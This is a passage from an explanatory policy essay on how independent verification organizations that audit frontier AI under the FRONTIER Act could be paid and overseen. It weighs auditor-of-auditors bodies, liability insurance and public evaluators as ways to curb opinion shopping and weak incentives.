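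One paper recommends paying regulators unless they missed unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule is similar, since an IVO keeps its business unless it overlooks a serious weakness. However, the government pays the regulators in the paper's model. Under the bill, the developer pays and can stop paying an IVO that did detect the weakness. The model's result also depends on somebody discovering what the regulator missed, which is hard when the regulator has the best access.

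Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent opinion shopping, in which companies choose favourable auditors. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They think researchers and policymakers should urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

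They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Such a body could compare auditors' work on similar models and notice if one was consistently easier to satisfy. It would still need enough expertise and access to judge the work, and it might hire from the same small group of specialists as the auditors and developers.

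Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from compulsory audits, though according to the paper, contributing doesn't imply endorsing all its claims. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing. According to Capitol Releases, AVERI's policy director called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its auditing provisions, but wanted improvements.

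### Insurers and public evaluators

AI Frontiers objects to letting developers choose and pay their independent verification organizations (IVOs), because this gives IVOs a financial reason to accept low standards. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money in a disaster, whereas an IVO would be immune from most lawsuits.

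This improves incentives, but only up to the limit of the insurance policy. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its policy pays at most $5 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk prevents an average of $500 million a year in damage but saves the insurer only $25 million. The insurer would press for the safeguard if it cost the developer $10 million a year, but not if it cost $100 million, although society would gain in both cases.

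Developers could shop for insurance too. If several insurers estimate the same risk honestly, the lowest quote will usually come from one that has underestimated it. Frequent claims would soon correct this mistake in car insurance, but an insurer of rare catastrophes could collect premiums for years without learning that it had charged too little. Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI developers. Brundage and colleagues mention that some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

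A government could instead do the most sensitive work itself. *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors could examine governance and security, and test models without that access, under public supervision.

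If a public body ran the most important tests, developers could not shop for a lenient assessor. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to do this. A public evaluator would have to compete with AI companies for those people, and could come under political pressure to approve a model from a favoured company. The FRONTIER Act relies on private IVOs, but government officials would still need some of the same expertise to judge the IVOs' methods, order extra assessments and decide whether an IVO had missed a serious weakness.
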